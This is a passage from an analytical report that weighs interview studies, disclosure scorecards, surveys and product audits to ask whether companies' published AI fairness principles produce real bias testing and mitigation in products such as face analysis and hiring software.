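Siva and Peter are the closest these studies come to an example of substitution. Each took the existence of an internal system as a reason not to check for himself. But neither cited his company's published principles. Each trusted his company's reviews and people, and might have done so even if the company had published nothing about fairness. A value statement could add to that confidence, but these interviews don't show that it did.

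### From a test result to a launch

Suppose an ethics worker at the vendor of the hiring software described earlier, which penalises long commutes, wants the company to remove the penalty before the next release. Ahlawat and colleagues collected the experiences of 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies in 2023. Those experiences, and the ones in Ali's study, suggest what might happen if she raises her concern.

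To raise a concern about a release, an ethics team member first has to know that it is coming. Ethics teams often learned about products through personal contacts, and one interviewee said that release dates were sometimes kept secret. Product managers were often unaware of ethics teams, too. When Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, six replied, and only one of the six had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

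Next she needs access to the software and data about the applicants. One team in Ahlawat's study couldn't get a test version that matched the real product, so it had to write its own programs to collect the outputs. Other teams had no demographic data and sorted people by language, region or zip code instead. Without demographic data or a substitute, she can't calculate an impact ratio to test her concern.

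Suppose she manages it and reports a ratio of 0.60. The product team can then dispute how she identified the groups or ask what the ratio should be. If nobody set a limit in advance, the discussion may last until the release date.

A team that accepts there is a problem still has to agree to fix it. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics professionals had much more control over measuring problems than over mitigating them. This makes sense because measuring a problem doesn't disrupt anyone's work, whereas removing the commute penalty might delay the release or make the software worse at predicting which recruits will stay. The product manager decides whether to make that change. One interviewee's team had built a fairness metric into the company's standard testing platform, where every engineer could see it, but found it harder to get people to act on it.

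An ethics worker can appeal to senior managers but may not succeed. An applied scientist who joined a major project three months before launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures.

More often the parties compromise. They may schedule the full repair for a later release, which is sensible if they follow through, or choose a quick patch that hides the symptom. Interviewees at different companies said that some faults reported in the news after a generative AI product's release were already known inside the company, which had not prioritized fixing them. This is relevant to the deception claim because it shows that somebody knew, but it doesn't show that the people who wrote the company's principles knew or meant to hide anything.

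Even if everyone involved sincerely supports the company's values, the software could still often ship with the penalty in place. To prevent this, the ethics worker has to hear of the release, get the data, persuade the team that 0.60 is a problem, get the product manager's consent and see the repair through to launch. If each step has an 80% chance of success, all five succeed only about 33% of the time. At 90% each, the figure is 59%.

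Some arguments do persuade companies to act on a concern. According to one of Ahlawat's interviewees, a single lawyer who says that regulation requires a change can override any amount of disagreement among executives. Ethics workers also made progress by presenting bias as a product defect, and during public crises they briefly gained the power to alter models directly. Our ethics worker is in a fairly good position, because employment law applies to hiring. One product manager told the researchers that when a concern carries no legal risk and addressing it would make the product perform worse, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

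Ahlawat and colleagues call the result minimum viable ethics, after the "minimum viable product" that start-ups release to test a market. Companies fix problems that a regulator, many customers or a newspaper might notice. Their value statements usually make much broader promises, but that breadth gave the ethics workers interviewed little bargaining power.

### Why the risk falls on individuals

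When no rule requires a bias test before launch, an employee who asks for one is personally responsible for the request. An ethics worker who delays a release causes colleagues to miss a target, and perhaps a promotion. Everyone can see the harm from an unnecessary delay, but if she is right and the company listens, the scandal she prevented never happens, so nobody can point to it at her next performance review.

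Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, told Ali and colleagues that he left because of this pressure. He expected that if a serious problem appeared near a launch, he would be the one to find it and would in effect have to become an unprotected whistleblower. He also thought it unreasonable to leave such decisions to people who were often too junior to make them.

The burden of speaking up isn't shared equally. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, observed that the people most committed to the work often belonged to groups that suffer discrimination. They felt the harms more keenly and so felt obliged to speak. She described an engineering culture that tolerated tearing people down, in which she had to answer hostile comments with tact. Several interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. This is perverse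 at a company that advertises its concern for fairness, because the employees most affected by unfairness suffer the most for pointing it out.

A formal procedure moves some of the risk of raising a bias problem from the employee to the organisation. If every release needs a completed bias test, with a limit the team set beforehand, reporting a bad result is part of the employee's job. Somebody still has to act on the result, but the employee does not have to justify having looked for it. If the company has only a statement of principle, she has to start the argument herself.

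### When ethics workers succeed

These studies include successes as well as failures. Ali and colleagues describe ethics workers who did change products, usually by finding a sympathetic manager or getting involved early, and they argue against treating all such work as ethics washing. But they say success depended too much on individuals. At the same company, under the same principles, one team might welcome an ethics worker and another might ignore her.

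A few interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment classed a product as a sensitive use, a committee had to review and approve it. These interviewees mostly liked the arrangement. Others had mixed feelings about checklists, which don't correct anything by themselves, but agreed that a checklist could at least bring a problem to an expert's attention.

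Kate, who had held ethics roles at several companies, made her work as informal as possible. She told product teams that she had come to help them make a better product, and she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" because she considered them loaded. It reflects poorly on value statements that an employee responsible for fairness seems to have made more progress by avoiding the language companies use in their public documents.

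Her method also has a drawback. If staff can defend fairness only as a matter of product quality, they will struggle to defend it when the customer doesn't notice the bias, as can happen with hiring software.

### The limits of the interviews

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, at most one in six of those they approached. Many of the others cited confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. It is hard to know which way this skews the results, because people with grievances may be keener to talk, but those who have seen the worst may have signed the strictest agreements. Four of the interviewees refused to let the researchers record them, which suggests that they did feel that talking was risky.

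The interviewees also saw only part of what happened. An ethics worker may remember a recommendation that a product manager rejected but not know the commercial reason for the decision, or about a test that engineers ran without being asked. Smith's interviews are useful partly because they give the managers' side. Colleagues in other roles tend to see product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether ethical concerns get attention, whereas the managers mostly described themselves as upholding standards set above them. If engineers look to product managers for a decision and product managers look to executives, the decision might never get made.

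The agreement between the studies is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Ali's team and Ahlawat's recruited from the same small profession at around the same time, both partly through LinkedIn, so they may have spoken to some of the same people, or at least to staff of the same companies. One member of Ali's team worked at Google Research, and Google funded the study by Smith and colleagues. Given what the researchers reported, neither connection obviously biased the findings in the industry's favor.

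The most serious limit of these studies is that none of them measured bias in a product. An interview can show that a manager refused to delay a launch, but not how biased the software was or whether the team would have taken even less care at a company without written principles. The interviews therefore support the claim that companies' practices fall short of their stated values, and they explain how this happens, but the claim that value statements substitute for bias mitigation remains a plausible guess.

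### What has changed since the early studies

The companies that Metcalf and colleagues described in 2019 were new to this work. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies published up to August 2025 and found that much had changed. In studies from before 2022, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness, or had done so only after a public incident or because one colleague cared about it. From 2023 onwards, researchers more often met specialists with established testing procedures, and teams that looked for bias while they were still deciding what to build. Some companies had turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checks. One study in the review covered the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and by 2023 they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

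Part of the apparent progress may come from whom researchers now interview. A company that employs fairness specialists can offer them for a study, and specialists will naturally report more testing than developers in general. The follow-up of the same 26 people avoids that problem, though it records their impressions rather than their companies' test results.

Several practitioners told interviewers that they first realised responsible AI mattered when their company introduced an internal policy on it. Many in the US and UK became aware of it through company policies and public debate, while Europeans more often mentioned regulation. This is the clearest sign in the interviews that a written text changes anything inside a company, although the change was in people's awareness.

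Priorities have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest to the most recent, report that companies put responsible AI behind other development work. A similar number found that even the people responsible for it often lacked the necessary training. Some practitioners tried to remove bias simply by deleting the column for sex from their data. Others ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. In the few studies of areas with existing privacy and anti-discrimination laws, including human resources, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

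The best evidence in favour of principles is a survey by Smith and colleagues of 303 people in product management and related jobs, mostly in the US, UK and Canada. About 30% had tested generative AI for fairness or bias, and 20% had taken none of the steps the survey listed. Respondents whose organisations had responsible AI principles were more likely to report each of the eight practices in the survey, after the researchers allowed for industry and company size. The odds ratios ranged from 1.83 for protecting data privacy to 7.06 for taking a course in responsible AI.

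Smith and colleagues describe an odds ratio of 7.06 as meaning that people were seven times as likely to take the course, which overstates the difference. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 25% of the group without principles had taken the course, their odds would be one to three, and multiplying those odds by 7.06 would give a rate of about 70%. That rate would be a little under three times as high, which is still a large difference.

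The substitution claim predicts the opposite, less mitigation where there are principles, so the survey counts against it but doesn't refute it. Leaders who care about fairness will probably both publish principles and pay for courses, so the principles may not have caused the mitigation. The same respondents also reported both the principles and the practices, and people keen on the subject are more likely to notice principles and to say they follow the practices. The accompanying interviews suggest a modest role for principles. Product managers said that principles helped them justify raising a concern when leaders visibly backed those principles, and that incentives mattered too. Without that support, several saw a gap between what their industry wrote and what it did.

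More recent research looks at people who use AI in their jobs rather than people who build it. In June 2026 the Institute of Business Ethics and the learning company Acteon published interview research on organisations with AI principles for their employees. Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (2026) reports their conclusion that an organisation can fail to notice a gap between its principles and its employees' behaviour. Siva's confidence in his company's reviews is consistent with this.

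Developers have also started writing down values for software to follow. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) examined 40,079 files in which developers give instructions to AI coding agents, which now write much of the industry's code. Unlike most company principles, the ethical content in these files took the form of concrete rules. But the rules mainly concerned developers, maintainers and others involved in the project, and much less often the public who would use the software.

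Nobody has yet tested whether the agents obey these files. This experiment should be much easier than the one with 105 professionals, because a researcher can have an agent build the same hiring software a thousand times with a fairness rule and a thousand times without it, then measure the impact ratios.

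## How wide is the gap when outsiders measure it?

Outsiders can compare many more companies than interviewers can reach, but they rarely see test results or internal emails. Most score what companies publish or survey companies about themselves. Both methods have found a wide gap between promising responsible AI and giving evidence of it. But none of the assessments described here measured bias in a product, and some gave companies credit for doing very little.

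### Principles without assessments

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that rates large companies on their effects on society, looked for public evidence of AI governance at 200 technology companies. It assessed them in 2025 and released the results in early 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* gives the main counts.

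| Public evidence | Companies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| AI principles | 77 |
| Respect for human rights as part of the principles | 41 |
| Commitment to a regional or international AI framework | 38 |
| An explanation of internal AI governance | 24 |
| A comprehensive human rights impact assessment of AI systems | 0 |

The other 123 companies, among them Oracle, Spotify, TSMC and Uber, had no public AI principles, so on this evidence the claim of a gap between principles and practice doesn't apply to them. Of the 77 that did have principles, at most 24, or 31%, explained how they govern AI internally. Such an explanation might name the committee that reviews a product or the manager who can delay a release. These details mattered a great deal to the ethics workers in the interview studies, but publishing them doesn't prove that anyone has ever delayed a release.

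The zero in the last row means that no company's disclosures about human rights impact assessments met the Alliance's criteria. Such an assessment examines how a system could harm people's rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, and what the company should do about it. The Alliance wants companies to disclose the assessment's scope, the groups affected, the AI functions covered and the results. Some companies said that they conduct assessments but rarely gave these details. The closest to meeting the criteria was an assessment that Microsoft commissioned of technologies it licenses to law enforcement agencies.

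The World Benchmarking Alliance credited 6 companies with such assessments in 2023 and 16 in 2024. It has since made its criteria stricter, so the drop from 16 to zero doesn't mean that 16 companies stopped doing the assessments.

In the wording used by Wikirate, a website that collects data on companies, the indicator also requires a company to disclose that it conducts the assessments. A company that calculated impact ratios every month but published nothing would not meet it. A company could meet it without ever calculating an impact ratio if it interviewed the affected groups, listed discrimination as a risk and published a full assessment. The zero is good evidence that technology companies are secretive about the effects of their AI, but much weaker evidence about how many of them test for bias.

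A UNESCO report found a similar pattern. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, 40% of companies reported that a board or committee oversees AI, but 72% didn't report any AI impact assessment. These figures, too, describe what companies report.

### Promises to the White House

Scoring a company is fairer when it has promised something specific. In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

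The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence, excluding leaks and news reports. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. If they had guessed at random with the same overall share of yes scores, they would have agreed about half the time, so the criteria guided the scoring but left a lot to their judgement. The whole team discussed the disagreements.

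The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. These scores show very little about bias, though they are the figures people are most likely to repeat.

The seventh commitment shows why. Its title covers research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". But Wang and colleagues took their indicators from a later sentence, which lists what companies will do and doesn't mention bias. The four indicators are advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and empowering trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. Bias appears only in the detailed criterion for the last indicator, as an example of a risk that the team should have the resources and authority to address.

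Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce each scored 75% on a commitment with bias in its title by earning three points unrelated to bias, out of a possible four. Adobe had published research on fairness in language models, which is the kind of work the title describes. It earned nothing because Wang and colleagues didn't count this as AI safety research.

Only three of the 30 indicators have scoring rules that require companies to do or report something about bias. One of the three covers red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A fourth indicator, on safety evaluations, mentions bias in its scoring rule only to specify that testing for toxicity and bias isn't enough to earn the point.

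| Indicator | Where bias comes in | Companies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming covers all the listed risks | Bias and discrimination are on the list | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| The company reports on societal risks | Fairness and bias are the examples | 7 (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Nvidia, OpenAI) |
| The company empowers its trust and safety team | Bias is one of the risks the team should address | 2 (Google, Inflection) |

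No company met all three.

Seven of the 16 companies got a point for reporting on societal risks, but not all of those points are evidence of bias testing. Wang and colleagues gave a short reason for each score, and only the reasons for Anthropic and Cohere mention bias or discrimination. Amazon got its point for tests on hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, and OpenAI for assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the effects on different occupations. The companies' documents may contain more about bias than these notes do, but the scores don't show that all seven companies reported on it.

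Microsoft didn't get this point, even though its 2022 Standard contained more detailed fairness requirements than most companies have published. The researchers used one flagship model per company for indicators about a particular model. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a fairly small language model, and they found no report on its societal risks. This is a reasonable way to score 16 companies consistently, but it can miss most of what a large company does.

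Some points were easy to earn. Cohere got credit for reporting its model's limitations because it listed the languages the model supports. OpenAI described several safety problems with its model but got no credit because the description wasn't comprehensive. Eight companies automatically received all four points for watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that people can identify it) because they didn't make image or audio models. Palantir, one of the eight, also received three automatic points for protecting its models from theft because it didn't develop frontier models, so half of its 14 points were automatic. Without the automatic points, the average for all 16 companies would fall to about 49%.

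Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties and blame many of them on the vague wording of the commitments. They also note that companies mostly hadn't promised to publish evidence, so a missing document usually doesn't prove a broken promise.

The sixth commitment is an exception because companies agreed in it to report publicly on their models, including effects on "societal risks such as fairness and bias". Nine of the 16 had no report that the researchers accepted. A missing report is itself a failure to meet this commitment, so this is the best evidence of a gap in any of these measurements. A company could still argue that its model wasn't covered, since the commitments applied only to models more powerful than existing ones.

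The scores also describe companies as they were at the end of 2024, when OpenAI's flagship model was o1. They show what companies did in about the first year after making their promises, and shouldn't be used to rank them today.

### What organisations report about themselves

A survey can find work that companies don't publish, but researchers usually have to take the respondent's word for it. The Australian Responsible AI Index, which the research company Fifth Quadrant runs with government sponsorship, surveys organisations in all industries. Two-thirds of these organisations use AI systems from outside vendors, so the index mostly describes technology companies' customers, who decide, for example, how to use a hiring tool and whether to check it for bias.

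For the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), Fifth Quadrant surveyed people who make decisions about AI at 418 organisations with at least 20 employees. Respondents reported which of 45 practices, such as keeping records or testing systems regularly, their organisation had implemented or planned to implement. An implemented practice earned two points and a planned practice earned one. Fifth Quadrant weighted the points to produce a score out of 100, and the average was 43.

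Giving half credit for plans is generous. An organisation that planned to adopt all 45 practices but had implemented none would score 50, enough to place it in "Implementing", the second-highest of Fifth Quadrant's four bands.

The answers about fairness are more informative than the overall score. About 76% of respondents agreed that they had robust systems and processes to minimise unfair treatment by their AI, but only 41% had reviewed their training data and algorithms for bias, 39% used tools to help mitigate it and 34% had selected fairness metrics. At least 35% of organisations therefore claimed to have robust systems without having reviewed their data and algorithms for bias.

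The same person answered both questions, so this gap can't come from one department not knowing what another has done. Some respondents may have been relying on a vendor's checks. But only 21% of organisations had assessed a vendor's claims about performance when planning to use someone else's model, so many of these respondents were probably accepting the vendor's claims without checking them.

Organisations that used AI for riskier purposes, such as recruitment, reported more safeguards. They scored 58 on average, compared with 34 for those with the lowest-risk uses. This is encouraging for job applicants, but the difference may be because organisations with riskier uses are larger and have used AI for longer, both of which were associated with higher scores.

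### Are these organisations overconfident?

In 2025, Fifth Quadrant called a gap between confidence and practice its most significant finding. The widest gap was 35 percentage points: 58% of respondents rated their human control of AI at 8 or more out of 10, but only 23% had implemented specific oversight measures.

That comparison exaggerates the gap. The 23% had measures designed for self-learning or autonomous AI systems, and many ordinary systems may not need them. A larger group, 37%, had ways for people to intervene in important AI decisions, which is much closer to the subject of the confidence question. With that figure, the gap is 21 points, which is still large.

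In 2026, Fifth Quadrant reported results from nearly 250 organisations that had chosen to complete an online version of the index. In *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, it concluded that these organisations were not overstating their progress.

| | 2025 survey (418 organisations) | Online self-assessment (nearly 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Had engaged leadership on responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
| Had an AI risk or governance committee | 33% | 45% |
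| Used tools to help mitigate bias | 39% | 36% |
| Had reviewed data and algorithms for bias | 41% | 32% |
| Had recourse for people harmed by AI | 30% | 21% |
| Average index score | 43 out of 100 | 44 out of 100 |
| Average rating of own ability | 7.4 out of 10 | 5.9 out of 10 |

Part of the disagreement about overconfidence probably comes from who answered. Fifth Quadrant found the 2025 respondents through a commercial survey panel, and all of them were responsible for their organisation's AI strategy or had significant influence over it, so they were in effect assessing their own work. The later organisations sought out a self-assessment tool, which people are more likely to do when they suspect something is missing.

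Fifth Quadrant also changed its method, from comparing confidence in each area with particular practices in 2025 to comparing the average self-rating with the average index score in 2026. If the 2026 method is applied to both groups and the ratings are converted to a scale of 100, the 2025 respondents rated themselves 31 points above their index score and the 2026 respondents 15 points above. The ratings and the index aren't really equivalent, since a respondent might give a 10 without thinking that it requires all 45 practices. On these figures, the 2026 group still looks overconfident, but less so than the 2025 group.

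The survey findings also conflict, less obviously but more importantly for bias, on whether commitment comes before safeguards. In 2026, Fifth Quadrant concluded that organisations had involved their leaders and formed committees but often lacked practical safeguards. Fairness was the weakest of the five areas, at 7 out of 20, as critics of value statements would expect. In the larger 2025 survey, however, organisations were more likely to have reviewed their systems for bias than to have engaged their leaders. Critics who cite only the 2026 figures are therefore selecting the evidence that supports their view.

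The figures also don't show that bias reviews became less common between the two reports. The two groups had similar average scores but were quite different. In the later group, 31% were in the lowest band, compared with 17% in 2025, and 21% were in the highest, compared with 12%. Fifth Quadrant still takes the similar averages as a sign that 44 is a fair reading for the whole country.

The two groups do agree that most organisations don't review their AI for bias. The figures of 41% and 32% are not far from the result of Smith and colleagues' survey, in which 30% of respondents had tested generative AI for fairness or bias. If people tend to flatter their employers, the true figures are lower.

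### Asking chatbots about their own training

In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared what OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek published with what their chatbots answered. The researchers read all four companies' websites, counted words in technical reports from three of the companies, and asked each chatbot five questions about its development, including how its developers had trained it to promote fairness and minimise bias.

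The website review produced the most useful results. None of the companies explained how its commitments to responsible AI shaped the design of its chatbot, and none named a person accountable for keeping them. Both findings are easy for others to check, and they matter because a company can easily neglect a promise that no particular person has to keep.

The word count is much less useful. Aaronson and Moreno found 391 uses of words connected with responsible AI in about 97,900 words. They give this as .004% of the text, but it is 0.4%, a hundred times higher. *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025), George Washington University's press release about the study, repeats the error.

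The choice of words is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The list includes "fair", "safety" and "open" but not "bias" or "discrimination", so a company could fill a chapter with bias tests and add almost nothing to its count. More than half of DeepSeek's 65 matches were for "open" and related words, which can refer to open-source software. Even with a better list, it isn't clear how often a technical report should use such words. A single table of error rates for different groups would be more useful than many sentences containing "responsible".

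The chatbots' answers are even weaker evidence. All four answered that their developers had filtered the training data to reduce bias, but a language model has no memory of its training. It learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and further training makes some kinds of answer more likely than others. Neither stage gives the model a record of what the engineers did or why.

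A chatbot can give correct facts about its own development if they appear in its training documents, in the developer's instructions or on a web page it looks up. Otherwise it will probably produce a plausible answer based on what people usually write about AI. Developers often write that they filter data to reduce bias, so a chatbot could easily give that answer whether or not its own developer had done so.

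A vague answer is no better as evidence, because a developer could run thorough bias tests and never publish the details, leaving its chatbot with nothing specific to repeat. The university's press release nonetheless suggested that vague or evasive answers about fairness meant that these principles weren't part of the chatbots' training.

In a follow-up study, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) put five new questions to older and newer chatbots from the same companies. GPT-4o said that OpenAI doesn't train future models on conversations unless users opt in, while GPT-5 said that it may do so unless they opt out. DeepSeek's R1 said that it doesn't train on personal data from users' conversations. The newer V3.2 said that it does, and referred to a data leak and a South Korean regulator's findings. Those details appear to come from news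 coverage, which anyone could read without asking a chatbot.

Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge in the follow-up that chatbots aren't designed to give verified information about themselves. They argue that the answers are still useful because developers train chatbots to respond consistently, so the answers show what developers care about. This is partly right. If newer chatbots describe more specific steps for helping a user in distress, their developers have probably worked on the subject. But if a company trained its chatbot to describe the company's work on fairness, the description would be one more value statement. The follow-up focused on users' rights and welfare and didn't repeat the question about fairness.

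A better use of a chatbot is to give it a task and compare the results, as in the test with Mike's and Maria's identical proofs. This tests the product without relying on the chatbot's knowledge of its own history.

### What a disclosure score can miss

In an invented example, 40 of 100 companies test their products thoroughly for bias, and 24 of them publish good evidence of it. The other 60 do no testing, but 12 of them publish a document that sounds convincing enough to earn the point.

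| | Earns the point | Doesn't earn it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for bias | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Doesn't test | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

In the index, 36% of companies test for bias, close to the true figure of 40%. But the index is wrong about 28 companies, and a third of the companies that get the point for testing don't test. A customer who used the index to choose a vendor would be misled more often than the headline figure suggests. In reality, nobody outside the companies knows the numbers in the table, so the total could also be far too high or far too low.

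Companies can have good reasons not to publish the results of bias tests. An impact ratio of 0.60, for example, could help a rejected applicant's lawyer, while a company that never ran the test has no such result that could be used against it. Scoring companies on what they disclose can therefore favour one that writes well about fairness over one that tested for bias and found some.

Wang and colleagues see companies' control over their own scores, through what they choose to publish, as an advantage. This is fair to the companies, but it also means that the easiest way to raise a score is often to write another document. Edelman described the same pattern with civil rights policies, which came to count as compliance once outsiders accepted them. Wang and colleagues mainly recommend that commitments specify what evidence would be enough and let the public verify it. They praise Anthropic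 for a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but note that the page doesn't establish whether those actions were sufficient. Compulsory publication, which New York City requires for bias audits of some hiring tools, removes part of companies' choice about what to publish, though counting the published audits would still measure only how many documents exist.

These measurements provide even less evidence about the substitution claim. Wang and colleagues suggest that a public commitment can make a company appear to act while it changes nothing, but they couldn't test this because all 16 companies had signed. The seven that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. If commitments replaced action, one might expect the earliest signers to score lower. But the first group included most of the leading AI developers,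 which had more to report and more staff to report it.

In the Australian survey, 81% of organisations in the lowest band had adopted AI standards or guidelines, compared with 100% in the highest. This is also evidence against substitution, but it is weak because the same respondents reported both the standards and the practices.

The World Benchmarking Alliance's data come closest to offering a useful comparison, since 123 of its 200 companies have no AI principles. But a company that publishes its principles is probably more willing to publish other things too, so a researcher would have to compare the two groups' products rather than their documents. Nine companies, including Logitech and ServiceNow, first published AI principles in 2025, but the Alliance's data don't include bias tests of their products. Tests of those products from before and after publication, alongside tests of products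 from similar companies that still had no principles, would provide evidence about whether principles substitute for bias mitigation.

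## Do companies that promise fairness build fairer products?

Nobody has shown whether companies that promise fairness build fairer products. Researchers have tested many products for bias, but they have seldom compared them with similar products from companies that made no such promise. The tests do show how biased some products were while their makers were publicly committed to good practice, and what happened after outsiders published the results.

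### Face analysis before and after a public test

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that labels a face as male or female. Existing sets of test photographs contained too few people with dark skin (in one set, 86% of the people had lighter skin), so the researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which let the researchers compare darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

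In spring 2017, the three products labelled 88% to 94% of the faces correctly, and a company could truthfully have advertised those averages. But the products mislabelled 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but at least 61% of the errors.

Portraits from the African parliaments tended to be lower quality, which might have explained the difference. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were sharp and evenly lit and showed people with a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors in that set were on darker-skinned women.

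The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 with the company names removed, and published the results with the names in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
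| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions by then, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Amazon's and Kairos's products made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so they had the same kind of bias that the first study had found in the other companies' products.

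The comparison between Amazon, IBM and Microsoft is fairly good evidence that a public test can achieve something that a general commitment doesn't. All three companies helped found the Partnership on AI in 2016, and so had publicly committed themselves to good practice. IBM and Microsoft still had very biased products a year later, and Amazon had one two years later. An important difference by August 2018 was that somebody had published error rates for IBM's and Microsoft's products but not for Amazon's. IBM's *Principles for Trust and Transparency* can't explain its improvement either, because IBM published them in May 2018, about three months after it released the better product.

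No one tested Amazon's product in 2017, which makes the comparison much weaker. If its error rate for darker-skinned women was 33% then, it hardly improved while the named companies improved a great deal. If the rate was 50%, Amazon improved about as much as IBM and Microsoft without any public criticism from the first study. A rate that high is unlikely, since guessing would also produce an error rate of 50%, but Amazon may well have improved by a smaller amount.

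Companies may also have been working on better versions before they saw the paper, or may have tuned their software to this kind of portrait. They never received the test photographs, but the paper explained how to assemble a similar set.

Companies can also choose a flattering way to measure their own progress. IBM reported a 3.5% error rate for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the outside test found 17%. IBM had counted only the faces that its software classified with at least 99% confidence. Both figures can be correct, but a customer who used every answer the software gave would have seen an error rate closer to 17%.

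An improvement on one task also doesn't guarantee an improvement on another. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms, most of the industry's, on tasks that included judging whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were between 10 and 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. The response to *Gender Shades* may also have been unusual. Raman and colleagues describe only a handful of examples of companies changing their practices to avoid bad publicity, regulators or lawsuits.

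### What hiring vendors promised

In 2017, the documentation for the three face-analysis products gave no accuracy figures for gender classification. Vendors of hiring software have said much more about bias. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined what these vendors promised.

The researchers started with a list of the 300 best-funded recruiting start-ups and added 22 companies from two industry reports. They excluded companies that had no English website, didn't assess applicants at the screening stage, didn't obviously use predictive technology, or gave too little information. That left 18 vendors, whose products scored applicants on questionnaires, recorded video interviews or games. In April 2019 they followed every link on each vendor's website, read the white papers and watched the webinars.

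| What the vendor's website contained | Vendors out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Any mention of bias | 15 |
| A claim about legal compliance or unequal selection rates | 7 |
| The four-fifths rule by name | 3 |
| Any information about validation | 5 |

Validation means checking that a test predicts how well people will do the job, or measures something the job needs. Two of the five vendors in the last row only claimed to have validated their tests. HireVue advertised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment", but Raghavan and colleagues recorded no information about validation from its website. Another vendor, Knockri, called its AI unbiased because its database was so broad that it contained no single picture of the ideal candidate. A broad database is a reason to hope for a fair result, but an employer would still need to see the selection rates.

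HireVue and pymetrics, whose assessments include games, described their methods in the most detail. Each built a model and compared its selection rates for different groups. If it found a large difference, it removed inputs closely linked to a protected characteristic, or reduced their influence, and tested the model again. This is real mitigation, and both vendors said it usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

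The vendors that made concrete claims all focused on equal selection rates, and Raghavan and colleagues give a legal reason for this. Under US guidelines, employers only have to show that a test is valid if it selects groups at substantially different rates, so a vendor that satisfies the four-fifths rule spares its customers that work. But drawing names from a hat would also satisfy the rule, since it would select every group at about the same rate, and the employer would learn nothing about who can do the job. A promise of equal selection rates therefore needs some evidence of validity, and most of these vendors' websites had none.

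The researchers had no access to the models or the employee data, and they chose not to request demonstrations because they wanted to assess public information. They couldn't tell whether a vendor was doing more or less than it promised. They also stressed that many of these companies existed because their founders wanted a fairer alternative to ordinary hiring.

### One vendor's promise and four million applications

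Outside researchers later obtained data from pymetrics. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that the company's software screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The research agreement gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto the work. The study is the best available comparison of a vendor's promise with its product, because the applicants were real and the data cover the month when Raghavan and colleagues read the company's website.

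Applicants played a set of online games. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. The model then recommended applicants who played like the employees. An employer was unlikely to consider anyone the model didn't recommend.

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people. The impact ratio was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, and pymetrics had published a similar result.

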